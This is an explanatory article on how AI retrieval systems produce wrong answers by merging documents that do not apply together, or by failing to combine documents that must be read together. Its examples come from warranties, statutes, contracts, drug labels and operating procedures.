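# When AI systems must not combine sources: versioned procedures, drug labels, statutes and contracts

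## What it means for one document to govern an answer

AI systems that answer questions from a company's or government's files usually collect several relevant passages and write one reply from them. This works well for most questions. But when only one of the documents applies to the person asking, the reply can combine accurate statements into an answer that is correct for nobody. This problem arises with warranties, statutes, drug labels, contracts and operating procedures.

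Pinecone's *True, Relevant, and Wrong*, an essay by a company that sells search software for AI systems, gives an invented example. An electric utility sells toasters and also administers a scheme called Program X. Retail purchases have a 24-month warranty from the date of purchase. Program X covers an appliance for 12 months from enrolment, and only if the customer has registered it. A customer asks the support chatbot to replace a broken toaster. The chatbot says yes, provided the toaster failed within 24 months of purchase. It adds that Program X appliances have 12 months of cover and need registration, and it promises to ship a new toaster or send a voucher. Every statement comes from a company document that the chatbot cites. But if this customer's toaster came through Program X and failed in month 18, the claims department will refuse to replace it, even though the chatbot's reply began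 with a yes.

The essay includes no error counts and its publisher has a product to sell, so the toaster example is only an illustration. For this customer, the Program X terms are the *governing document*, meaning the one document, in one version, that settles a given question for a given case. A document's *scope* is the set of conditions under which it applies, such as dates, place, product, parties and version. The retail warranty is accurate, current and official, but its scope doesn't include this customer's toaster.

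### Why merging usually helps, and when it cannot

Pooling sources is sound practice when the sources are evidence about one fact. Medicine has the most careful version of it in meta-analysis, the statistical combination of results from separate studies. Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, a chapter of the Cochrane handbook for reviewers of medical research, explain that many studies are too small to be convincing alone, and that pooling can also settle apparent conflicts between them. The basic method is a weighted average:

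pooled estimate = Σ(Yᵢ / SEᵢ²) ÷ Σ(1 / SEᵢ²)

Here Yᵢ is the effect that study i measured and SEᵢ is its standard error, so more precise studies count for more. Pooling two studies with standard errors of 0.20 each gives a standard error of about 0.14, so the pooled estimate is more precise than either study's own. The simplest form of the method assumes that all the studies estimate the same underlying effect. A looser form lets the effects differ as long as they are related. Deeks and colleagues warn that a pooled result can mislead badly when the studies are biased or vary too much.

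Neither form applies to the toaster warranty. The company created one rule for retail buyers and another for Program X members by issuing the two documents. Because the documents are not imperfect measurements of a single true warranty length, averaging their terms of 24 and 12 months gives 18 months, a term that no customer has.

Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Version- and Scope-Aware Question Answering over Normative Documents*, call this second kind of content normative knowledge and contrast it with general knowledge, such as scientific fact. Observation, consensus or reasoning can show that general knowledge is correct, but a normative statement is correct only if it traces to a document from the right issuer, in force on the right date, for the right place and class of person. Their examples extend beyond law to product terms, service catalogues and operating procedures. Wang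 and colleagues sell a system built on this distinction, so their performance figures warrant caution, but their commercial interest hardly affects the distinction itself.

One document can govern an answer while other sources on the same subject are only evidence about that document. For example, a reader may reasonably weigh two newspaper reports of a new tax rate against each other, because both are evidence about the statute that sets the rate.

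The governing document can change through *supersession*, in which a later or higher document replaces all or part of another. In a test question by Wang and colleagues, a 2023 municipal guideline expired in May 2025, and a separate document from 2024 governed after that. As described, a case from March 2025 falls under the older guideline even though the newer document already existed, so "use the latest document" is not a safe rule. Often a later document changes only a few articles of an earlier one. The two must then be combined through *consolidation*, which means applying the amendments to the earlier text to produce the text now in force. Lawyers have tests for when this is required.

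### Four different errors

Take the Program X customer again, registered, with a toaster that failed in month 18. The correct answer is that cover ended after month 12. A system can miss it, or miss a related answer, in four ways:

- A *merged answer* joins statements from documents that do not apply together, so that no source supports the whole. "You are covered, because you registered with Program X and the toaster failed within 24 months."
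- A *wrong-document answer* follows a single document faithfully, but that document does not govern the case. "You are covered, because the warranty runs for 24 months."
- *Invention* has no document behind it. "Program X covers toasters for three years."
- *Needless separation* is the refusal to combine documents that must be read together. A system reads the Program X terms alone and promises to ship a toaster to a region where a separate fulfilment document allows only vouchers.

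An AI system can also produce a merged answer from a single document by treating several versions of it as one text, which is called *version conflation*. For example, a technician who gets a torque value from revision C of a procedure and a tightening order from revision D has a procedure that nobody approved.

The usual safeguard, checking each sentence against its citation, catches invention but does little against the other three errors. Each half of a merged answer passes the check, and so does the whole of an answer drawn from the wrong document. Needless separation can also pass. *Why AI Agents Get the Right Facts but the Wrong Answer*, an article by Shanmugam and Deb on Salesforce's engineering site and again a vendor's illustration, describes an AI agent that rejects a return because the policy allows 90 days and the purchase is older. Both facts are right, but the customer qualifies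 for an exception that depends on a product catalogue, an internal wiki and a membership record, which the system never assembled. Anyone who looks up the citation becomes more confident in the wrong decision. The case also shows why a flat ban on combining documents would be a poor solution, since it would replace merged answers with mistaken refusals like this one.

This differs from an ordinary factual disagreement between sources. In *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) had expert annotators label why the search results for each of 458 queries differed, if they did. Some results were out of date, some expressed rival opinions, and a few were false. For a query about how many countries recognise same-sex marriage, for instance, pages gave 35, 37 and 38. Only one number is correct at any moment, and it is sensible to prefer the most recent page.

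The two warranty documents do not disagree, since a person can accept both. Cattan and colleagues would probably class them as "complementary information", which includes questions too vague to have one answer, such as whether public transport is faster than driving (it depends on the city). For this class they recommend reconciling the partial answers into one response, which they deliberately chose over asking the user a clarifying question. That would serve the toaster customer well if the reply set out both branches and said who belongs in each, but blending the branches would produce the merged answer.

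Models are only moderately good at telling why sources differ. *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) found that the best model it tested chose the right category for about 70% of the same benchmark's queries. The paper also tested specialised classifiers, which return probabilities over fixed options. Publication dates had no measurable effect on the classifiers' choices, although the date often determines which document governs.

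### How retrieval loses the date, version and parties

Most document-based assistants use *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), in which a system searches a collection and a language model answers from the passages found. Anthropic's *Introducing Contextual Retrieval* describes the standard steps. Software splits each document into *chunks*, passages of at most a few hundred tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). A second model turns each chunk into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents the passage's meaning, and a database stores the lists. When a question arrives, the system embeds it in the same way, finds the chunks with the closest embeddings, and adds them to the language model's prompt.

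In newer systems, an AI agent controls this process. According to *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026), the agent decides as it works whether to search, what to search for and how often, but the underlying stages stay the same. Even when the agent searches repeatedly, it still draws on chunks cut beforehand.

The first problem is that cutting a document into chunks can separate a statement from the details needed to interpret it. Anthropic gives the example of a sentence from a financial filing: "The company's revenue grew by 3% over the previous quarter." The filing's cover page identifies the company and quarter, but the chunk includes neither. Contracts, statutes and procedures have the same layout, with the parties, effective date and revision number near the front and the operative clauses many pages later.

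*Towards Reliable Retrieval in RAG Systems for Large Legal Datasets* (Reuter, Lingenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which a standard system was asked whether the non-disclosure agreement of a company named Evelozcity lets the receiving party develop similar information independently. The clause that answers this refers to "the Recipient" and does not contain the name Evelozcity, the only word in the question that identifies the right contract. The system therefore returned the heading of a different company's agreement. Keyword search, which many systems run alongside embeddings, is good at finding rare names and codes, but only in chunks that contain them.

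Embedding search ranks texts by similarity of meaning, and two versions of a rule that differ in one figure mean nearly the same thing. Wang and colleagues describe pairs of official notices with almost identical wording, where an authority has repealed one of the two or where one applies to a neighbouring city. No similarity threshold will reliably separate them. Search can also miss the governing text when its wording differs from the question's. *Controlling Authority Retrieval* (2026) gives the example of a question about whether a drug's approval is still valid. The approval document closely resembles the question and comes back first, while the recall notice that superseded it uses different vocabulary and may not come back at all. For law, *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) argues that a system has to establish which version of a text was valid at a given time before it optimises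 for relevance.

*ContextNest* (2026) notes that standard RAG includes no version control and no *provenance*, the record of which document and version a passage or claim came from, although operators can add both. A common addition is a *metadata filter*, a hard rule that admits only passages tagged with the required document, version or date. The filter depends on correct tags, and Wang and colleagues concede that one wrong tag in their own system can remove the right document from the search.

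### Why a longer prompt does not restore them

A model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, has grown a great deal. *The Token Tax of Epistemic Accuracy* (Hamilton, Singh and colleagues, 2026) puts the limit for GPT-5.5 at 1.05 million tokens. A system with that much room can load whole documents, cover pages included, instead of chunks, and sometimes this helps. On safety questions about three workshop machines, Hamilton and colleagues got 73.1% correct answers with all the manuals in the prompt and 65.4% with embedding-based retrieval, though the full manuals took 26 times as many tokens. But as they point out, the evidence still has to be selected, and the model now does this internally.

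To answer from the right text, the model has to connect a clause to a date or a name thousands of words earlier, and to prefer that clause to its near-twin from another version. Language models do this through attention, which gives every piece of the prompt a share of a fixed total. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, writes the share that goes to the evidence as

a* = e^(s*) ÷ (e^(s*) + Σ e^(sⱼ))

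where s* is the score of the evidence and the sⱼ are the scores of everything else. Unrelated text scores low and takes little away. A passage that matches the question just as well scores about as high as the evidence, so a single one cuts the share to roughly a half, and three cut it to a quarter. Liu tested five small open models and found that neutral padding cost almost nothing, while statements giving a rival value for the same item caused most of the errors. An old version of a rule is exactly such a rival. Liu's task was artificial, though, and large current models may cope better. There is also a dispute about length: *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports losses from long inputs even without distracting text, which Liu disputes for retrieval tasks. And Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues (2026), in *MUDDLE*, found a loss of only a few points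 from adding whole look-alike documents. Theirs, however, did not contain an answer to the question, whereas a superseded version does.

Some of what the model needs is not in the document. A repealed regulation normally does not mention its own repeal, which is recorded in a later document that may not be in the prompt. Whether the toaster's owner belongs to Program X is recorded in a customer database. Many collections are also far too big to fit in the prompt. Wang and colleagues worked with about 73,000 documents, and a context window of 1.05 million tokens would leave about 14 tokens for each.

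### What different kinds of evidence can show

Legal and regulatory rules determine which answer is correct, including when documents must be combined, but they don't show how often AI systems get it wrong. Formal models can be used to work out what follows from a set of definitions, such as whether ranking by similarity can account for one document superseding another. The results apply to a real system only to the extent that the system fits those definitions.

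Controlled experiments such as Liu's are the best way to find a cause because the researcher changes one thing at a time, but many use artificial tasks or small models. Tests built from real records are closer to practice but harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues' system scored 97.7 out of 100 on 200 questions, against 88.1 for a Google service without added version rules, but the two systems also differed in language model, index and answer format, so the gap does not measure the effect of the version rules alone.

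Training studies can show that a model can learn to keep documents separate, at least on material like its training data. Reports from systems in use can prove that an error reached real people, but they rarely include the number of correct answers, and many come from companies selling a remedy.

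## Legal rules on combining statutes and contracts

Lawyers had to decide which texts a reader may combine long before AI systems did, and they have detailed rules for it. These rules forbid some combinations that look natural and require others that a cautious AI system would refuse to make. The details differ between countries, but most distinctions in American law have close counterparts elsewhere.

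### Law in force and law that applies

Barbara Landgraf resigned from her factory job in Tyler, Texas, in January 1986, after a co-worker had repeatedly sexually harassed her. A trial court found that the harassment had taken place but awarded her nothing, because federal employment law did not then provide for damages. In November 1991, while her appeal was pending, the President signed a new Civil Rights Act that let victims of intentional discrimination claim damages before a jury. The Act was in force when the appeals court ruled in July 1992.

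The 1991 Act still did not apply to Landgraf. In *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994), the Supreme Court held that an effective date does not by itself extend a statute to earlier conduct. The test was whether the new provision "attaches new legal consequences to events completed before its enactment". If it does, American courts presume that it does not apply to those events, because people should be able to find out what the law is before they act. An AI system that retrieved the 1991 Act, confirmed that it was in force and quoted it accurately would still have given Landgraf an answer from the wrong document.

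The presumption has exceptions. Congress can override it in civil matters by making its intention clear, although the Constitution forbids retroactive criminal punishment. A treaty can also apply retroactively. In 1801 the justices ordered the return of a captured French ship under a treaty signed a week after a lower court had condemned the vessel, because the treaty expressly covered captures still in dispute. New law also usually governs orders about future behaviour, such as injunctions, and which court may hear a case.

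A court may have to apply the old text to damages and the new text to an injunction in the same lawsuit. But Landgraf wanted to combine the employment law of 1986 with the remedies of 1991, which the Court's ruling does not allow.

A repealed federal penalty can still apply to an offence committed before the repeal. Under an old common-law rule, which the Supreme Court described in *Landgraf*, repealing a penalty also protected people who had already broken the law, but Congress reversed that rule for federal statutes. A system that deletes repealed statutes from its collection will lack the text it needs to answer questions about these earlier offences.

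### Valid time and transaction time

Legal databases need to track at least two kinds of time. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* separates *valid time*, the period in which a rule has legal effect, from *transaction time*, the moment an official system recorded it. The paper's example is Article 6 of the Brazilian constitution, which lists social rights. An amendment added housing to the list in 2000, so the answer to "Did the right to housing exist in 1999?" is no, even though the current text includes it.

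That question needs only valid time. To see when transaction time matters, suppose that the housing amendment took effect in February 2000 but clerks didn't enter it in the official database until late March. On 1 March the right existed, but a search of the database would not have found it. A lawyer advising a client today about events on 1 March needs valid time, while an auditor investigating why an assistant gave the wrong advice on 1 March needs transaction time, because the assistant may have reported its source correctly.

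The date a legal record was published can easily be confused with the date its rule took effect. The New York State Senate's *Additional Terms in Acceptance or Confirmation* (2014), an official web page with a rule on sales contracts, is marked as published on 22 September 2014, but New York adopted the rule in the 1960s. A metadata filter that took the publication date as the start of validity would wrongly exclude the rule from any question about a sale in 2010.

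Valid time can be divided further, because a law may enter into force on one date and apply to events from a different date. European standards for legal data record the two dates separately. Landgraf's case depended on the difference between them.

A rule can also change while its wording stays the same. The clause on the presumption of innocence in Brazil's constitution has had the same text since 1988. In 1991 the country's highest court held that the clause allowed imprisonment once a conviction had survived a first appeal. The court reversed that position in 2009, restored it in 2016, and reversed it again in 2019. Comparing versions of the text would not reveal any of these changes. For this reason Georgetown Law's *A Guide to Reading Interpreting and Applying Statutes* (2026) advises students to check for court decisions on a statute as well as for repeals and amendments. Readers have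 to read the statute together with the binding decision on it and check the dates of both.

### When a later law silently conflicts with an earlier one

Legislators often repeal a law by naming it, but sometimes they pass a new law that seems to contradict an old one without mentioning it. In *Morton v. Mancari* (1974), the Supreme Court rejected the argument that the newer law overrode the older one, although "the newer text wins" would be a natural rule for software.

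In 1934 Congress gave Native American applicants a preference for jobs in the Bureau of Indian Affairs, the federal agency that deals with tribes. In 1972 it banned racial discrimination in most federal employment. Other employees of the Bureau sued, arguing in their brief that "the most recent law or Act should apply". A lower court agreed, but the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the decision and left both laws in force.

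The justices drew part of their evidence from other statutes. Congress had exempted tribal employers from its general ban on job discrimination in 1964 and kept the exemption in 1972. Three months after passing the 1972 law, it created two more preferences of the same kind, for training teachers of Native American children. The justices thought it very unlikely that the same legislators had meant to abolish the preference at the Bureau. They also relied on the rule that a general statute does not displace a specific one, whichever came first, unless the legislature clearly intended it to.

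American courts therefore find implied repeal in only two situations, which a federal appeals court set out in a decision published by Justia. Either the two laws conflict irreconcilably, or the later one covers the whole subject of the earlier one and Congress clearly meant it as a substitute. The court found an implied repeal of an Act of 1926. In the first situation, the repeal extends only as far as the conflict, so a correct answer may have to combine the surviving parts of the older law with the new one.

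An AI system can miss an implied repeal because no document has to record it until a court recognises it. The system can use publication dates to tell which law is newer, but not whether both laws can operate together.

### The same rule in two places

U.S. states often have nearly identical laws, because each state enacts its own version of the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), a model law on commercial dealings. Section 2-207 of the UCC covers cases where the buyer's and seller's documents do not match.

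The Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 2-207* treats "additional or different terms" in an acceptance as proposals for addition to the contract. The corresponding sentence in the Texas version, Public.Law's *Tex. Bus. & Com. Code Section 2.207*, covers only "additional terms". vLex's *Battle of the Forms*, a teaching outline on contract law, explains that different terms contradict the other side's form, while additional terms deal with matters that the other form leaves out. The Massachusetts statute therefore has a rule for contradictory terms, while Texas courts must fill a gap in their statute.

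The test for combining legal texts is whether each one binds these parties in this matter. A strict rule of one jurisdiction per answer would be too narrow, since a business in Texas is subject to both federal and state law.

### When statutes must be read together

The duty to combine sources is clearest for amendments, which often consist only of instructions to strike some words and insert others. *The United States Code*, an explanation by the U.S. House of Representatives office that compiles federal law, gives the example of one section of the Social Security Act. Congress has amended it more than 40 times since 1982, sometimes adding whole subsections and sometimes renumbering existing ones. Anyone who wants the current rule has to consolidate those changes or rely on someone who has.

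Amendments must also be applied in order. If one amendment renumbers paragraph (b) as paragraph (c) and the next alters paragraph (c), applying them in reverse changes the wrong paragraph. For a question about a past date, the consolidation must include only the amendments that had taken effect by then.

A consolidated text may also be weaker evidence of the law than the documents it was compiled from. The United States Code arranges federal statutes by subject into broad titles, 27 of which Congress has enacted as law. The text of the other titles is presumed correct, but the U.S. House of Representatives says the original Acts prevail if the two conflict. The Congressional Research Service's *From Slip Law to United States Code* notes that the Code also omits some laws, including those that appropriate money, so a system that searches only the Code will miss them.

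Courts may also have to read separate statutes on one subject together. Lawyers call such statutes *in pari materia*, Latin for "on the same matter", and courts use one to help interpret another. In *Mancari* the Supreme Court said courts have a duty to treat two statutes as effective whenever they can coexist, unless Congress has clearly indicated otherwise. The Court repeated the point in *Epic Systems v. Lewis* (2018), which involved one law on arbitration and another on labour relations.

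Statutes read together can still differ in content, and comparing them may show that the difference was deliberate. In Landgraf, the justices compared the 1991 Act with a 1990 civil rights bill that the President had vetoed. The 1990 bill expressly covered pending lawsuits, but the 1991 Act had no such language. The justices concluded that Congress would have used similar words if it had wanted the same result. An AI system that copied the 1990 provision into its account of the 1991 Act would have concluded the opposite, that the Act covered pending lawsuits.

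The Congressional Research Service's *Canons of Construction* (2025) describes interpretive rules like these as presumptions that a statute's text and context can rebut, and it gives examples of rules that point in opposite directions. An AI system can use the rules to find the relevant statutes, but not as a formula for the answer.

### How contracts include and exclude other documents

The parties to a contract can decide which documents bind them. They commonly do this with an *integration clause*, also called a merger or entire-agreement clause, in which they declare that the signed document is their whole agreement. "Merger" means that the contract has absorbed earlier understandings, which in practice keeps them out of later disputes.

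The clause works with the *parol evidence rule*. When the parties adopt a document as the final expression of their terms, a court will not let either party contradict it with an earlier agreement or with something they said at signing. If the document is also complete, earlier agreements cannot add to it either. The rule for sales of goods is in section 2-202 of the UCC. The rule covers earlier letters, drafts and emails too, although "parol" suggests speech.

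A company's AI assistant may have access to a signed contract and the correspondence that led to it. A salesperson's email from two weeks before signing may promise a longer warranty than the contract does, in language much closer to the user's question. Normally the email is not part of the agreement, but it may still help a court interpret an ambiguous word or decide whether someone committed fraud. The parol evidence rule doesn't exclude later agreements, so an email sent two weeks after signing could record a valid change, depending on what the contract requires for changes.

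Through *incorporation by reference*, a contract can make another document part of its own terms by identifying it clearly and showing that the parties intend to include it. A passing mention is usually not enough. A one-page order form may incorporate a 40-page set of standard conditions, and an answer based on the order form alone would then be incomplete.

A statute or contract that incorporates another text may mean that text as it stood at the time or as later amended. For statutes, the Congressional Research Service describes a presumption that a reference to a specific provision "cuts and pastes" the text as it stood when the legislature made the reference, so later amendments to that provision do not carry over. A reference to a general body of law does pick up later changes. Careful contract drafters specify which version they mean by writing either "the security policy dated 1 March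 2025" or "the security policy as updated from time to time". Under the first wording, using a later policy in place of the March 2025 one would be version conflation.

Large contracts often consist of many documents, and an *order-of-precedence clause* ranks them. It might place a special order above the master agreement and the master agreement above a technical manual. The clause usually applies only where documents conflict. A requirement that appears only in the lowest-ranked manual is still binding, so discarding the manual would be needless separation. The ranking need not follow dates. Parties may agree that a master agreement from 2023 prevails over every later order. They may also limit a document's priority to one subject, as when a data-protection addendum prevails only on personal data.

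An ordinary *amendment* changes only the clauses it lists, so readers need the original too. An *amended and restated agreement* sets out the whole contract with the changes included. From its effective date, readers use the new text alone, and taking a missing clause from the original is normally a mistake. The original may still govern debts and breaches from before that date.

*Knowledge Graph RAG* (Chakraborty and Guha, 2026), a paper by two Google engineers, describes a hypothetical construction contract. The base contract of 2020 requires Grade 25 concrete and a minimum curing time of 14 days. A 2022 amendment replaces the concrete clause with one requiring Grade 30. A 2024 tender addendum replaces that clause in turn, requiring Grade 40 for the station box, the underground shell of a railway station, but allowing Grade 30 for unattached retaining walls. Neither later document changes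 the curing clause, so a builder working on the station box must follow the 2024 addendum for the concrete grade and the 2020 contract for the curing time. The 2024 change appears under the heading "Clarification", so a system that relied on titles to find amendments could miss it.

### When the two sides' forms disagree

Businesses often buy and sell by exchanging printed forms that neither side reads closely. The buyer's order and the seller's acknowledgement have different terms, but both parties perform the deal anyway. Section 2-207 covers this situation, and it can produce a contract whose full terms don't appear in any single document.

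Under the Massachusetts statute, a definite acceptance creates a contract even if it includes extra terms, unless the person accepting makes those terms a condition. Between merchants, the extra terms then become part of the contract automatically unless the offer ruled them out, they would materially alter the deal, or the other side objects within a reasonable time.

The official comments, which the D.C. Council publishes with its version of the section, give examples of what counts as a material alteration. A clause that removes a standard warranty would normally be material. Interest on overdue invoices normally would not, as long as the rate is within the range of trade practice. A clause that sets a time limit for complaints can become part of the contract if the period is reasonable and within customary limits, but a much shorter period requires express agreement. An AI system therefore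 can't decide from a clause's wording alone whether it becomes part of the contract, because the answer also depends on what is usual in the trade and whether anyone objected.

When both sides send confirmations of a deal and the clauses conflict, the comments treat each side as objecting to the other's clause, and both clauses drop out. A similar result follows when the forms do not create a contract but the parties behave as if they had one. The contract then consists of the terms on which the documents agree, plus the default rules in the Code:

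contract terms = (terms in both forms) + (the Code's default rules)

Suppose the buyer's form allows 60 days to report defects and the seller's allows 10. Neither period applies, and another section of the Code instead requires the buyer to give notice within a reasonable time after they discovered the defect or should have discovered it. It would be wrong to choose the newer form, choose the longer period or average the two. Courts disagree about how far the same approach extends to a contradictory term in an ordinary acceptance, and the difference between the Massachusetts and Texas wording matters in those cases.

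### A worked example: payment terms

In this invented example, a cleaning company called Northgate signs a master agreement with a client called Alder on 1 January 2025. Alder must pay each invoice within 30 days or owe a late fee of 2% of the invoice. On 1 July 2025 they sign an amendment that extends the deadline to 45 days for invoices issued from that day on and leaves all other terms in place. Northgate has a separate contract with another client, Birch, which allows 60 days and has no late fee. On 1 September Northgate sends Alder an invoice for $10,000, which Alder pays on 20 October. Does Alder owe a late fee?

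| Text used | Due date | Late fee | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder's master agreement and amendment | 16 October | $200 | Correct |
| Alder's master agreement alone | 1 October | $200 | Wrong date, with the right fee by luck |
| Alder's amendment alone | 16 October | Unknown | Needless separation |
| Birch's contract alone | 31 October | None | Wrong-document answer |
| Birch's 60 days with Alder's 2% | 31 October | None | Merged answer |

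The correct answer must combine 45 days from one document with 2% from another, because the amendment changes one term and preserves the rest.

Birch's 60 days are irrelevant, even though they come from a genuine, current contract with the same supplier. They can't serve as a default, a sign of normal practice or a way to fill a gap. Only a term in Alder's own agreement could make them relevant, such as a promise to match the best terms given to any other client, and this agreement has no such promise.

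In the second row of the table, the superseded 30-day term produces the right fee, but if Alder had paid on 10 October, the same term would have produced a $200 charge that Alder did not owe. Someone testing a system would miss this error if they checked the fee but not the due date.

The answer changes if the invoice is dated 15 June 2025. It would be due within 30 days, even though the amendment took effect before that deadline, because the new term covers only invoices issued from 1 July. The answer also changes if the parties signed an amended and restated agreement, with 45 days to pay and no late fee, instead of an amendment. Combining the 45-day term with the 2% fee would then be an error. The two statements would be the same as before, so their wording alone could not show whether to combine them.

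### What to settle before joining two legal texts

A system that proposes to use two legal texts in one answer needs to settle several questions, and the order matters because an early answer can make the later ones unnecessary:

1. Does each text bind these parties, in this place? Birch's contract fails here, and its date and wording no longer matter.
2. Which date does the question depend on? It may be the date of an event, an invoice, a contract or a court order.
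3. Was each text in force on that date, and did it apply to those events? The 1991 Civil Rights Act passed the first half of this question and failed the second.
4. What connects the texts? One may amend, replace, incorporate or outrank the other. If they share only a subject, one may help to interpret the other, but its terms do not transfer.
5. If one text displaces the other, how much does it displace? The remainder usually still applies.
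6. If the texts appear to conflict, can both have effect? If they cannot, the system needs a rule that says which prevails.
7. Has a court changed the meaning of either text without changing its words?

Some of these questions have no settled answer. Before 1994, lawyers advising Landgraf could cite one Supreme Court precedent for applying the law in force at the time of judgment and another against retroactive effect. The Court accepted that "any test of retroactivity will leave room for disagreement in hard cases". For repeals that no official act has recognised, *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* recommends that a system flag the question for a human lawyer instead of silently choosing a text.

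## Rules on combining drug labels, clinical guidelines and operating procedures

Drug labels, clinical guidelines and operating procedures also have dates, versions and scopes, but an answer that merges them can physically injure someone. The difference between two of these documents is often a physical fact, such as how a drug dissolves or whether a vessel is still under pressure.

### What a drug label governs

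In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a prescription drug and its labelling together. The manufacturer proposes the text, including the diseases the drug is for. *FDARxBench* (Xiong, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), an AI test built with FDA reviewers, calls the labels "legally authoritative". That authority is limited to the product, and another company's version of the same drug has its own label.

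FDA labelling includes the prescribing information for doctors, the leaflets for patients and the text on the carton. Because these all describe one product, readers can combine them and often have to. *LABEL* (Rayeed, Stewart and Ma, 2026) took 1,416 pairings of a drug with a condition that makes it risky from a medical database and looked for each condition in the drug's labelling. The "Contraindications" section listed only 2.61% of them, while the whole label listed 22.88%. Most of the safety information was in other sections, such as the boxed warning at the top. The database often uses narrower disease names than the labels do, which may partly explain why the other conditions were not found.

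AI systems are not very good at combining sections of a single drug label. Xiong and colleagues wrote 17,223 questions about 700 labels, including 3,400 that need information from two sections of the same label. Ten models averaged 40% on these two-section questions when the prompt contained the whole label. When it contained only the relevant passages, accuracy was between 65% and 82%. The newest models tested were GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, so current models may do better. An AI grader compared each answer with a short reference answer and may have marked some fuller answers as wrong. Every question comes with the correct label, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a system would choose the right label or mix two labels.

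### Where a generic's label may differ

FDA approves a generic drug by reference to a product it has already approved, usually the brand-name one. eCFR's *Content and format of an ANDA* (an ANDA is a generic maker's application) requires the generic's labelling to be the same as the reference product's, apart from certain permitted differences, such as expiry date, formulation or the omission of a use that a patent still protects. The applicant must set the two texts side by side and explain every difference.

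For most questions, an answer from the brand's label is also right for the generic. The main exception is when the generic's label omits some of the brand's uses, which lawyers call a "skinny label". The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Patent Infringement Liability for “Skinny Label” Generic Drugs* (2026) describes one such case, involving Amarin's drug Vascepa. FDA approved Vascepa in 2012 for people with very high levels of certain blood fats. In 2019 it approved a second and more common use, reducing cardiovascular risk in some patients who already take statins. Amarin held patents on the second use, so the label of the generic that Hikma began selling in 2020 lists only the first. Amarin sued anyway, and in June 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously ruled for Hikma.

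Suppose a patient taking Hikma's generic capsules asks whether FDA approved them for reducing heart risk. It did not, and an assistant that relied on Vascepa's label could wrongly say yes. But the patient may want to know whether the capsules *can* reduce heart risk. Vascepa's label is good evidence for that, because the generic has the same active ingredient and Hikma had to show that it is bioequivalent, meaning the body absorbs it in much the same way. The generic's label omits the heart use because of a patent, not because the capsules work less well, and doctors may prescribe an approved drug for uses outside its label. An assistant that used only the generic's label could mislead the patient about whether the capsules can help.

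Versions of one label can also contradict each other. When Amarin added the heart indication to its label, it removed an earlier statement that the drug's effect on cardiovascular risk was unknown, according to *Supreme Court Clarifies Skinny Label Induced Infringement Standard Backing Generic Drugmakers*, a summary by the law firm Fenwick. An assistant that merged the two versions would say both that FDA approved the drug to reduce cardiovascular risk and that its effect on that risk is unknown.

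The newest brand label isn't always the right model for a generic's label. Generic makers revise their labels after the brand's label changes, so the two can differ for a while. Sometimes the brand-name product has left the market. Draft FDA guidance, quoted in slides by Florence, Jung and Peterson (2019), says that applicants who cannot find the reference label may start from the label of another generic that used the same reference product. FDA's *Generic Drugs* says that a 2020 law allows updates to some generic labels after the reference product has left the market, for instance to include new scientific evidence. The generic's label can then be more up to date than the brand's last one.

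### Different products with the same ingredient

Paclitaxel is a cancer drug that comes in more than one form. The older form is dissolved in a solvent, while Abraxane consists of tiny particles of paclitaxel bound to albumin, a blood protein. A version of the Abraxane label on FDA's website warns in capital letters against substituting Abraxane "for or with other paclitaxel formulations". An older version from FDA explains that binding the drug to albumin may substantially change how it behaves.

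The dosing differs too, according to the copy of the label in PrescriberPoint's *Get your patient on Abraxane (Paclitaxel)*. For metastatic breast cancer, the standard Abraxane dose is 260 mg per square metre of body surface, given over 30 minutes. The usual dose of the solvent-based form is 175 mg per square metre over three hours. Either dose is a correct answer to a search for "paclitaxel dose breast cancer", but a nurse who gave the solvent-based drug at the Abraxane dose would exceed the usual amount by almost half.

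Rayeed and colleagues' study shows how easily software mixes products in this way. To cover drugs that several manufacturers sell, they searched openFDA, the FDA's public database, by generic name, then substance, then brand, and pooled up to five labels for each drug. But a search for tretinoin, an acne treatment, can return the label of a gel that combines it with the antibiotic clindamycin. That label has a warning about inflammatory bowel disease because of the clindamycin. In the pooled data, the warning became evidence that people with Crohn's disease should avoid tretinoin.

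The researchers noticed this and kept the combined label because an ordinary search system would also return it. That is reasonable in a study of how often labels mention a risk, but an assistant advising someone about plain tretinoin cream would need to check which ingredient the warning concerns, as the paper recommends. The paper reports this as a single case, so it gives no estimate of how often pooling labels brings in a warning about a different ingredient.

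A metadata filter has to identify the exact product. Filtering for "tretinoin" would not solve the problem, because the gel's label is correctly tagged with that name. It would also admit the labels of tretinoin capsules, which treat a rare leukaemia and have much graver warnings. Xiong and colleagues include each label's set ID in their data. This ID stays the same when the manufacturer revises the label, so a system also needs the version to tell revisions apart.

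### When labels must be read together

When someone takes two drugs, the warnings on both labels apply. An interaction may appear on only one of the labels, particularly if one drug is much newer, so an assistant that checks a single label can miss it. Some labels also call for a second drug. In one treatment plan on the Abraxane label, staff give gemcitabine, another cancer drug, immediately after Abraxane, so they also need gemcitabine's label for its preparation and warnings.

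American labels for over-the-counter acetaminophen (paracetamol) carry a warning not to take it with any other product that contains acetaminophen. People have to read the other product's label to follow that instruction. If two products each allow 3,000 mg a day, a person who takes both in full stays within the limit on each packet but gets 6,000 mg, well above the usual maximum of 4,000 mg.

In all these cases the labels belong together because one person takes both drugs. Using labels to compare two drugs is riskier, because the manufacturers probably ran different trials with different patients. If one label reports headaches in 8% of patients and another in 12%, that doesn't show that the first drug causes fewer headaches. Many labels caution against exactly this comparison. A rule in the eCFR similarly requires manufacturers to have adequate and well-controlled studies to support a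 comparison with another drug for the same use.

### How often clinical guidelines agree

A clinical guideline is a set of recommendations for treating patients, usually from a medical society or a public body. It combines evidence with judgement about costs, risks and what patients want. Few guidelines are legally binding, but one can still govern an answer, for example when a hospital has adopted it and a doctor asks about the hospital's policy.

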